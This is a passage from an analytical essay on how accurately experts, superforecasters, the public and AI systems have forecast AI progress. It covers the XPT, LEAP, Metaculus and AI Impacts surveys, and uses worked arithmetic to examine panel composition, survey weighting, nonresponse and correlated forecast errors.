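Both groups gave too little probability to fast progress, and the superforecasters gave it less than the AI experts did. Steinhardt's median for MATH was almost the same as the experts' (80.7% compared with 80%), but he gave a wider range, which AI had only a 7% chance of exceeding. He attributed the wider range to having practised calibration more. On this question, the AI experts seem to have known roughly where the score was heading but been too confident, a problem that training in forecasting is supposed to reduce.

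The comparison also suggests that the superforecasters did worse partly because they missed the news about Minerva. It had already reached 50% on MATH when they made their first forecasts for 2024, which had a 95th percentile of just 55%. They raised their forecasts a great deal in later stages. The AI experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time, which a generalist could also learn by reading one paper, if they knew which one to read. This can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters' forecasts remained lower than the experts' even after they caught up.

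Sarma and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. This slightly oversimplifies the comparison, because the researchers judged in each year were different people forecasting under different conditions. Steinhardt's poor opinion of researchers in the first year was based on hallway conversations. In the second year he was judging his own forecasts and those of the XPT's experts, who had competed for a prize. Researchers who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than their colleagues, and Steinhardt thought that this selection and extra effort could both explain the improvement.

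Some of the best-informed people may also have stayed out. One commenter had taken part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT, but skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public. Another replied that prediction markets should welcome such information. A third objected that employees and testers have promised to keep it secret. If most insiders keep that promise, contest results won't reflect the knowledge that gives insiders their clearest advantage, and will understate how well they could forecast.

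### Benchmarks and results in the real world

Forecasters on Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. It found that forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. These errors cancelled out across all the questions, so the forecasts showed no overall bias.

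The crowd's forecasts were still more accurate than always answering 50%. Metaculus calculated that they had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, compared with 0.25 for the 50% answers (lower is better). Metaculus's own forecast, which gives more weight to better forecasters, scored 0.182.

One superforecaster's explanation suggests why generalists might do worse on benchmarks than on other questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he said he expected slower growth in self-driving trips than the average expert did because he gave more weight to regulation and physical obstacles. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Allowing for such delays makes sense when forecasting taxis or hydrogen plants, but a model's score on MATH doesn't need regulatory approval,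 so forecasters who routinely allow for them will tend to predict benchmark progress too late.

In two studies of AI in biology, forecasters' accuracy differed between tests and practical work. The experts in both specialised in biology or biosecurity rather than AI, so neither study measures the accuracy of AI insiders. In the first, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

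Both groups expected AI to match the virologists years later than it did. Experts expected it in the 2030s, but it had happened by 2025. Both groups also thought the timing would affect how much danger AI posed. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists.

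The second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found the opposite. It describes a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks in a molecular biology laboratory. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices in each half would complete all three tasks.

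| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no significant difference, though all three groups had expected it to help. The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts. The virologists were furthest off, despite knowing the laboratory work best.

This is weaker evidence for generalists than it appears, because much of the virologists' error had nothing to do with AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed without it, perhaps because people who do these tasks every day forget how hard they once were. The two groups' median forecasts of AI's effect were similar, with superforecasters expecting it to add 8 percentage points and virologists 10. The samples were also small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between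 the groups' predictions.

### People close to AI, forecasting 2025

The survey on AI progress in 2025, which the AI Digest ran through its newsletter and social media, shows how well people close to AI can forecast a single year of progress. Of the 421 respondents Epoch AI counts, nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less, so they were not senior researchers. They were also not typical of the AI field, since half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

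| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 means matching human experts. The forecasts were very accurate on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on OSWorld and Cybench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. This record is far better than the XPT's, but the task was easier because respondents were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three and had already seen AI beat earlier forecasts. No group of superforecasters took the survey, so it is not evidence that insiders were more accurate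 than superforecasters.

The respondents, who believed that AI was about to transform the world, made less accurate forecasts on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the leading AI companies' revenue to reach $16 billion, but it was almost twice that, at $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

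Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One likely reason is that progress was uneven, so bolder forecasts were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. The results of three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, fit this explanation. They did especially well on Cybench, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 points, but each one's worst forecast was too high, on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. Overall, they ranked 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 scored respondents, according to the AI Futures Project.

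Forecasters can also make the same benchmark predictions but expect human-level AI at different times. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree largely about how much a high benchmark score means, so no number of correct benchmark forecasts could show which of them is right.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario and finds that quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted rate. For example, the scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

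The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the project first grouped similar predictions to keep those seven from dominating. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The grade for the time horizon varies even more, depending on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario, but at 66% of the pace of the curve on the project's graph, which contained an error.

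One of the project's larger misses came from overestimating how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. After lowering that estimate, the project's figure for the end of the year was about the same as the one it had originally used for the start of the scenario. Inside-view forecasters need to know the current state of AI, and even people close to the labs misjudged this part of it.

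Other predictions in the scenario were close. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, and the project judges most of its descriptions of AI products to be on pace. The project graded its own predictions, but it also published a spreadsheet of the quantitative predictions and results, so critics can repeat the grading.

The XPT's AI experts expected too little progress between 2022 and 2025, while *AI 2027* predicted somewhat too much for 2025. Lowering every insider's forecast to correct for hype would have made the XPT experts' forecasts less accurate.

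### LEAP's questions in late 2026

LEAP should eventually be a better test than any of these. Few of its questions have closed, but some results are already clear enough to compare with the forecasts.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the public's median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3 hours, slightly below the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours. If Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for September is roughly right, all three groups were too low by about three doublings, and the differences between them hardly matter.

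The superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts did, and the public expected it even later than the experts. Naam's estimate implies that AI has already reached that horizon, which would make the superforecasters the least wrong, but METR hasn't confirmed that AI has reached it.

Superforecasters also expected AI to beat their score on ForecastBench sooner than the other groups did. Their median forecast was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and superforecasters. This doesn't show that AI has beaten them, but it suggests that all three dates were too late and that the superforecasters' was the closest. Experts had the better record on AI tests in 2022, but superforecasters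 seem to have been more accurate on these two questions.

FrontierMath provides less evidence about which group has been more accurate. The best score rose by about 17 points in 2025. Another gain of that size would take it past the public's forecast of 50% for 2030 but not the experts' forecast of 75%. Murphy and colleagues found that 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. Because the best score can only rise, a forecast can turn out to be too low well before 2030, but it can't be shown to be too high until then.

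LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes since 2000. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein reports that further computer checks confirmed it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

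In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2027, the earliest date in the question, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. All three groups thought it unlikely to happen so soon, so the result doesn't favour any of them.

The experts' figures for the two earlier dates are close to what a simple base rate would give. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is:

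1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from September 2025, when the survey closed, the formula gives about a 9% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. It covers a solution by anyone, with or without AI. The median expert's forecast therefore looks much as if mathematics would continue at its old pace until 2030, with AI helping on whichever problem was solved next.

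Forecasters who used this base rate explicitly tended to give low probabilities. Those who gave high ones mostly ignored it or argued that AI had changed the situation. Many cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. They were right to expect a solution soon, but the proof that arrived in November came from another company and concerned a different problem.

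Individual experts disagreed far more than the groups did. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Some of the low answers had more to do with the prize's rules than with AI. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so several forecasters concluded that an award by 2027 was almost impossible however good AI became. If LEAP waits for the award, the 2027 question will resolve as "no", and people who expected AI to fail will score better than those who expected it to succeed.

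## How the make-up of a panel changes its combined forecast

Individual experts disagree so much that a combined forecast can depend on which of them answer. Suppose one group on a panel gives an event a 60% chance and everyone else gives it 20%. If the group makes up 14% of the panel, the mean forecast is 25.6%. If it makes up 28%, the mean is 31.2%, which is 5.6 percentage points higher although nobody has changed their mind. In general:

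change in mean = change in the group's share × gap between the two averages

Here that is 0.14 × 40, or 5.6. The more a group's forecasts differ from everyone else's, the more doubling its share changes the combined forecast.

The median is less predictable. If everyone in each group gave the same answer, the median would stay at 20% until the group answering 60% made up half the panel, then jump to 60%. Real answers vary within each group, so the median moves more smoothly. The table shows how many percentage points the forecast rises when that group's share of the panel grows by 14 points, assuming answers are spread evenly around 20% and 60%.

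| Combined forecast | Share rises from 14% to 28% | Share rises from 43% to 57% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Median, answers within 20 points of each group's average | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Median, answers within 5 points of each group's average | 1.1 | 32.5 |

When the make-up of a panel changes, the median forecast moves less than the mean if many answers lie close to the median, and more if it crosses a gap between two groups of answers. Using the median therefore limits the influence of a small group with unusual views, but makes the combined forecast unstable when the panel is split evenly between two views.

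### Who accepted LEAP's invitation

LEAP's organisers knew enough about the people they invited to check whether those who responded were different from the rest. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will improve the world most, compared with 14% of those invited. They defined ties broadly, including anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had received money linked to the movement.

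Staff of the top AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of those invited. If lab staff and effective altruists both expect faster progress than other experts do, the shortage of lab staff partly offsets the excess of effective altruists. For example, if belonging to either group adds 20 points to a person's forecast, the extra effective altruists raise the mean by 2.8 points and the missing lab staff lower it by 2.

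To correct for such differences, the organisers used raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It gives each respondent a weight, then adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time until the weighted panel resembles the people invited. Suppose 100 people answer, in the same proportions as in LEAP, and four of the eight lab employees also have ties to effective altruism. The pollster proceeds as follows:

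1. Count each person with ties as half a person (14 ÷ 28) and everyone else as about 1.19 people (86 ÷ 72). People with ties now make up 14% of the total, but lab employees make up only 6.8%.
2. Scale the lab employees up to 18% and everyone else down to 82%. This pushes the share with ties back up to 15.9%.
3. Repeat both steps. After the second round, 14.05% have ties and 18% work at labs, and further rounds bring the shares closer still.

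Each lab employee without ties now counts as 3.3 people, and each person with ties who works elsewhere counts as 0.39. Giving so much weight to a few answers makes the result less precise. A common way to measure this loss is to divide the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. In this example that gives 76, which means the 100 weighted answers are about as informative as 76 equally weighted ones.

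Murphy and colleagues reweighted the experts by raking on seven characteristics, including age, experience and continent, and gave each of the four professions equal weight. In the first survey, this lowered the share with ties to 12% and raised the share at top labs to 16%. The forecasts barely changed, and the typical change in the experts' median was zero in each of the first three surveys. The largest changes were a fall of 0.38 standard deviations and a rise of 0.28, or about 6 and 4 points on a question where the experts' forecasts had a standard deviation of 15 points.

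This is reassuring, though the median may hide some of the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if many of them say 20%, the weights can change a lot while the median stays at 20%. Murphy and colleagues also left the weights out of their statistical tests of how far experts differ from superforecasters and the public, so the share of people with ties to effective altruism in those comparisons is still twice what it was among the people invited.

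Raking can't correct for differences that nobody measured. It uses the lab employees who answered to represent those who didn't, which works only if the two groups hold similar views. Employees who are busy training a frontier model or worried about revealing secrets may be less likely to join, and may also know more. Lab employees made up 8% of respondents, which was probably only about two dozen people.

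The organisers also had to choose what mix of professions the panel should reflect. People from industry made up 36% of those invited, but weighting the professions equally gave them 25%. Neither share is right for every purpose. An organiser who wants to know what lab researchers think should choose a different mix from one who wants economists to have an equal say.

A panel's membership can also change after it starts. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% from the first to the second, then by only 4% from the second to the third. If people who expect slow progress drop out first, the median will rise even if nobody who stays changes their answers. LEAP's comparison of 2025 with 2026 avoided this problem by including only people who answered both times.

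### Volunteers in the XPT

The XPT's experts were less representative than LEAP's. The XPT's organisers contacted universities, companies and research groups, but also advertised on blogs and Twitter, then chose the applicants with the most expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% had spent more than 200 hours working on threats to humanity's survival, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

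The experts might therefore have expected faster AI progress because of the circles they moved in, and not because of what they knew. A rough calculation shows how strong that influence would have to be. On the four AI outcomes, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, a gap of 14.9 points. The groups' shares of meetup attendees differed by 33 points. To explain the whole gap, attendees would have to give probabilities 45 points higher than everyone else:

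14.9 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 45

If meetup attendance explained the whole gap between the two groups, the figures in both would be about 51% for attendees and 6% for the rest. A difference that large seems unlikely, so the experts' connections probably explain only part of the gap. The calculation treats the groups' figures as means and assumes that the AI specialists attended meetups as often as the other experts.

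The XPT recruited its experts through an open advertisement, which left no list of the people who saw it and didn't apply, so nobody could have raked the panel as LEAP's organisers raked theirs. But an unrepresentative panel can still forecast well, as the XPT's experts did compared with the superforecasters. The respondents to the survey on AI progress in 2025 were even more unusual. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 90% of them expected human-level AI by 2040, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. They still forecast most tests of AI research skills well. Reweighting them to match the whole AI field would have represented the field's opinion better, but might well have made those forecasts worse.

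### Surveys of conference authors

Early surveys of AI researchers were small and often relied on whoever came to a meeting. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, lists several earlier ones. One had 21 respondents from a 2009 conference on AGI, and another had 35 from a 2011 conference.

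Müller and Bostrom's survey was larger but still unbalanced. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of the 170 respondents came from an AGI conference, and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), respondents gave a median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence, and the AGI groups gave the earliest dates.

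In 2016 AI Impacts began surveying researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences instead, and the date moved later, to 2061, although Sarma and colleagues describe the surveys as showing a consistent shift towards earlier dates. The later date may reflect changes in the respondents and the question rather than growing pessimism among AI researchers. AI Impacts surveyed different people, with far fewer AGI enthusiasts among them. It also set a higher bar. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

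AI Impacts then kept its questions almost unchanged, so its own surveys are easier to compare with each other. The table combines response figures from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* with dates and later response rates from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Each date is when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Machines better at all tasks | Machines better at all occupations |
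|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI doing all tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys is a more likely cause of the larger shift than the change in who was surveyed. The organisers widened the survey in 2023 from two publication venues to six, but 58% of that year's respondents had published at the original two conferences, and their opinions were very similar to everyone else's.

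Asking the same people twice also rules out a change of panel. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which the combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. It included 49 people who had also answered in 2016. Their forecasts had not changed significantly, but the group was too small to detect a modest change.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* on methods described the results as "coming soon". The published dates were therefore given before most of the progress that LEAP's participants have seen, and are better evidence of how people answer surveys than of what AI researchers expect now.

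### How much nonresponse could matter

About 85% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey didn't take part. If half of the respondents hold some view, the share of all invited researchers who hold it could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

The extremes would require nearly all the missing researchers to agree with one another. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested a more realistic range. The largest differences in response rate between known groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5 to 1, and the commenter would be surprised if people's opinions about AI had a much stronger effect. The calculation uses odds:

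true odds = odds among respondents ÷ ratio of response rates

Suppose 40% of respondents hold a view, which is odds of 2 to 3. If people with that view were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, the true odds are 4 to 9, or about 31%. If they were less likely to respond by the same factor, the true figure is 50%. An error of about ten points in either direction matters, but it wouldn't make a common opinion rare.

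The organisers tried to keep opinions from affecting who responded. They wrote to every author they could reach, paid participants and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than humans. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up about 4% of those invited, less than four percentage points below their share of respondents. If they also gave probabilities 40 points higher than other researchers, their overrepresentation would raise the mean by about 1.5 points.

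AI Impacts also looked up information about people who hadn't responded. Women took part at 66% of the overall rate, but were only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. In all three surveys, they expected human-level AI sooner than researchers educated in North America did. In the 2023 survey, the gap between them and researchers educated elsewhere was 11 years, according to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

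Researchers educated in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than other researchers, but correcting for their lower response rate would barely change the combined date. Suppose they made up 30% of those invited. Because they responded at 84% of the overall rate, they would be about 25% of respondents. Weighting them back up to 30% would move an average date about half a year earlier. Even if they were half of those invited, the correction would be less than a year.

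### When the question matters more than the panel

The wording of a question changed the 2023 forecast by far more than any plausible correction for who answered it.

| Comparison in the 2023 survey | Difference in the date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers educated in Asia or elsewhere | 11 years |
| Asked for probabilities by given years, or years for given probabilities | 17 years |
| Asked about all occupations or all tasks | 69 years |

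The first row shows the gap between two whole groups, so a realistic change in the panel's mix would move the combined forecast by only a fraction of that gap. The other two rows compare people whom the organisers randomly assigned to different questions. These groups should have held much the same views, so the gaps between them must come mostly from the questions.

In the second row, some respondents gave the chance of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 40 years, while others gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years in the first format and 17 in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format produces more accurate answers, so they weight both equally.

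The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations is stranger, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do nearly every occupation, or come close. The organisers told only those asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also had people consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before asking about all occupations, which may have reminded them of difficulties that people don't think of when asked about "every task". Grace and colleagues say they can't explain the gap.

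The way analysts combine answers also affects the forecast. For the 2023 survey, analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Averaging the dates themselves would have been useless. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) includes raw data on the number of years people gave until a 50% chance of automating all occupations. The median was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people entered enormous numbers.

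Adamczewski reanalysed the survey using the median probability for each year, and combined the answers about tasks and occupations. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. News reports had mostly used the date for tasks, 2047, but the new analysis of the same respondents gives only about a 20% chance by then.

Adamczewski also found that opinion about automating all occupations was highly polarised. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave probabilities near zero and many others near 100%. Because few answers fell in between, a modest change in who responds could greatly change the median probability for those years. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was better than the mean, and recommended always showing the range of opinion as well.

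### Why independent errors help

A varied panel has an advantage even if nobody knows which members are best, because their mistakes can cancel out. How much they cancel depends on how independent the mistakes are. Suppose n forecasters have errors with the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. Averaging adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², and divides the total by n²:

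variance of the mean's error = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If forecasters' errors are independent, the correlation between them, r, is 0, and the average of ten forecasts has a tenth of the error variance of a single forecast, σ². If r is above 0, the variance of the average's error never falls below rσ², however many forecasters join. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average's error gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate.

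| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters count as | 10 count as | Any number count as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces error less than averaging five with independent errors. An organiser would therefore gain more from finding people who make different mistakes than from inviting more of the same kind. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback in LEAP's design, which gives everyone the same background figures. This saves time and probably prevents some bad answers, but it also makes the remaining errors more alike.

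The XPT's median forecast scored about one standard deviation better than the typical participant, which is a large gain for a method that doesn't require identifying the best forecasters in advance. If participants' scores roughly followed a bell curve, the median forecast would have scored better than about 84% of participants.

The formula covers only errors that vary around zero from one forecaster to another. If everyone forecasts too little progress, the average forecast will also be too low. The XPT's experts and superforecasters erred in the same direction on all four AI outcomes and both climate technologies, so averaging the two groups could improve on the worse group but not on the better one. For the Olympiad gold medal, the average is about 5.5%, below the experts' 8.6%. Mixing experts and generalists beats both groups only when the right answer lies between their forecasts,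 or when the two groups err in different directions on different questions.

### AI systems as panel members

AI systems now forecast roughly as well as superforecasters and cost far less than people. An organiser could add dozens of them to a panel, but the combined forecast would improve little if they all made the same mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly the errors of three older models were correlated. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that already had answers. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, 1 or 0. The correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77, so the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the result.

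The models also all overestimated the chance of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores were 0.161, 0.182 and 0.183. Given these figures and the correlations, averaging the three forecasts should give a score of about 0.15, slightly better than the best single model. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084.

Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the models act like a single oracle with some noise. The comparison may exaggerate how alike the models are. If two forecasters both give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.8, even if they reached 20% for unrelated reasons. If two forecasters predicted coin tosses, and their answers scattered independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.92 by Spiro's measure, because the coin itself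 causes most of the error. The figure of 1.2 forecasters correctly describes how little averaging helped on these questions, but it doesn't show that the models had the same blind spots.

Newer systems may behave differently from the three models in Spiro's test, which received only the question and some background. The best systems of 2026 search for recent information and often combine several models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi AI's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets in July 2026. The institute's rankings measure accuracy, so they don't show whether two systems with equal scores make the same mistakes. Systems that read the same news and use the same underlying models probably still share many errors, so an organiser should measure how correlated their errors are before counting ten of them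 as ten independent forecasters.

How closely AI systems' errors resemble people's matters just as much. If a person and an AI system are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by 25%. At a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only 5%. Good Judgment argues for using "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it as long as the two make different mistakes.

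People who consult AI before they forecast could weaken that advantage. Spiro tested for this using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect as people learned more about the outcomes. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it covered only a short period after ChatGPT's release. Far more people use AI now, so a human panel in 2026 may be less independent of AI systems than it looks.

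### Weighting forecasters by their record

An organiser can give more weight to people who have forecast well. The best-known procedure for experts is Roger Cooke's "classical model". Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate for a set of test questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. The organiser then scores each expert on calibration, which is how often the truth falls within their ranges, and on informativeness, which is how narrow those ranges are. An expert who does well on both gets a large weight, and one with poor calibration may get none.

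The potential gain depends on how much forecasters differ and how well the organiser can measure it. Suppose one forecaster's typical error is 10 points, another's is 15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The best weight for the first forecaster is:

(σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) = (225 − 30) ÷ (100 + 225 − 60) ≈ 0.74

| Weights on the better and worse forecaster | Typical error of the combined forecast |
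|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 9.8 points |
| 74% and 26% | 9.0 points |
| 26% and 74% | 11.9 points |

Choosing the right weights improves the forecast by 0.8 points, but giving each forecaster the other's weight makes it worse by 2.1. After only a few questions, luck can easily make the worse forecaster look better, so equal weights are a sensible choice when track records are short.

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy seems to help on AI questions when their track records are longer. Metaculus's weighted forecast had a Brier score about 12% lower than that of its ordinary crowd forecast. Its weighting method differs from Cooke's procedure but follows a similar principle.

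Giving accurate forecasters more weight changes a combined forecast only if their forecasts differ from those of less accurate forecasters. Murphy and colleagues checked this for 832 of LEAP's public participants, who had earlier answered 24 short-term questions on other subjects. They compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The two halves did not differ significantly on 50% of the forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. Giving that half extra weight would therefore not have consistently raised or lowered the public's forecasts of AI progress.

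The same problem limits Cooke's method for distant dates. An organiser could ask AI researchers to predict next year's benchmark scores and weight their long-term forecasts by their accuracy, but the follow-up to the XPT found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs. The researchers given more weight would hold much the same range of long-term views as those given less, so the combined forecast would hardly change.

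## Why debate has not closed the gap on long-run forecasts

If track records can't show whose long-run forecasts to trust, forecasters might still resolve their disagreements through debate, and the XPT gave them four months to try. Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a median estimate of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups were about as far apart, in relative terms, on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists (9% and 1%).

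Extinction is a different subject from AI progress, but anyone who forecasts it has to consider how capable AI will become and how quickly. These arguments therefore also show how the two groups reason about AI in general.

### Four months of persuasion

Participants in the XPT refined their forecasts in teams over the tournament's four stages. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that ordinary tournaments suit long-run questions badly because feedback comes slowly. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what the others will say and earn rewards for predicting well. Karger and colleagues found that, despite these incentives, neither side materially changed the other's views.

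In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander looked for an explanation. He doubted that people had adjusted their answers to look good, because humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the 0.38% forecast over the 3% one by only 99.62 to 97, or 1.03 to 1. He also doubted that the participants were incompetent. Where past data existed, as on global warming, both groups used it sensibly and gave similar answers. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics and dangerous AI.

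Alexander took more seriously the possibility that many participants didn't know enough about AI. He quoted Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, who hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to focus on at least 15, so nobody could spend long on the main points of disagreement. Many superforecasters thought recent progress was the same kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who didn't understand how AI could understand causality. He pointed that person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, but suspected they had other doubts that they never got round to describing.

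McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful AI would become. Disagreement about AI's power can't explain most of the gap on extinction, though. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median forecast rose only to 1%, a third of what the experts had given without that assumption.

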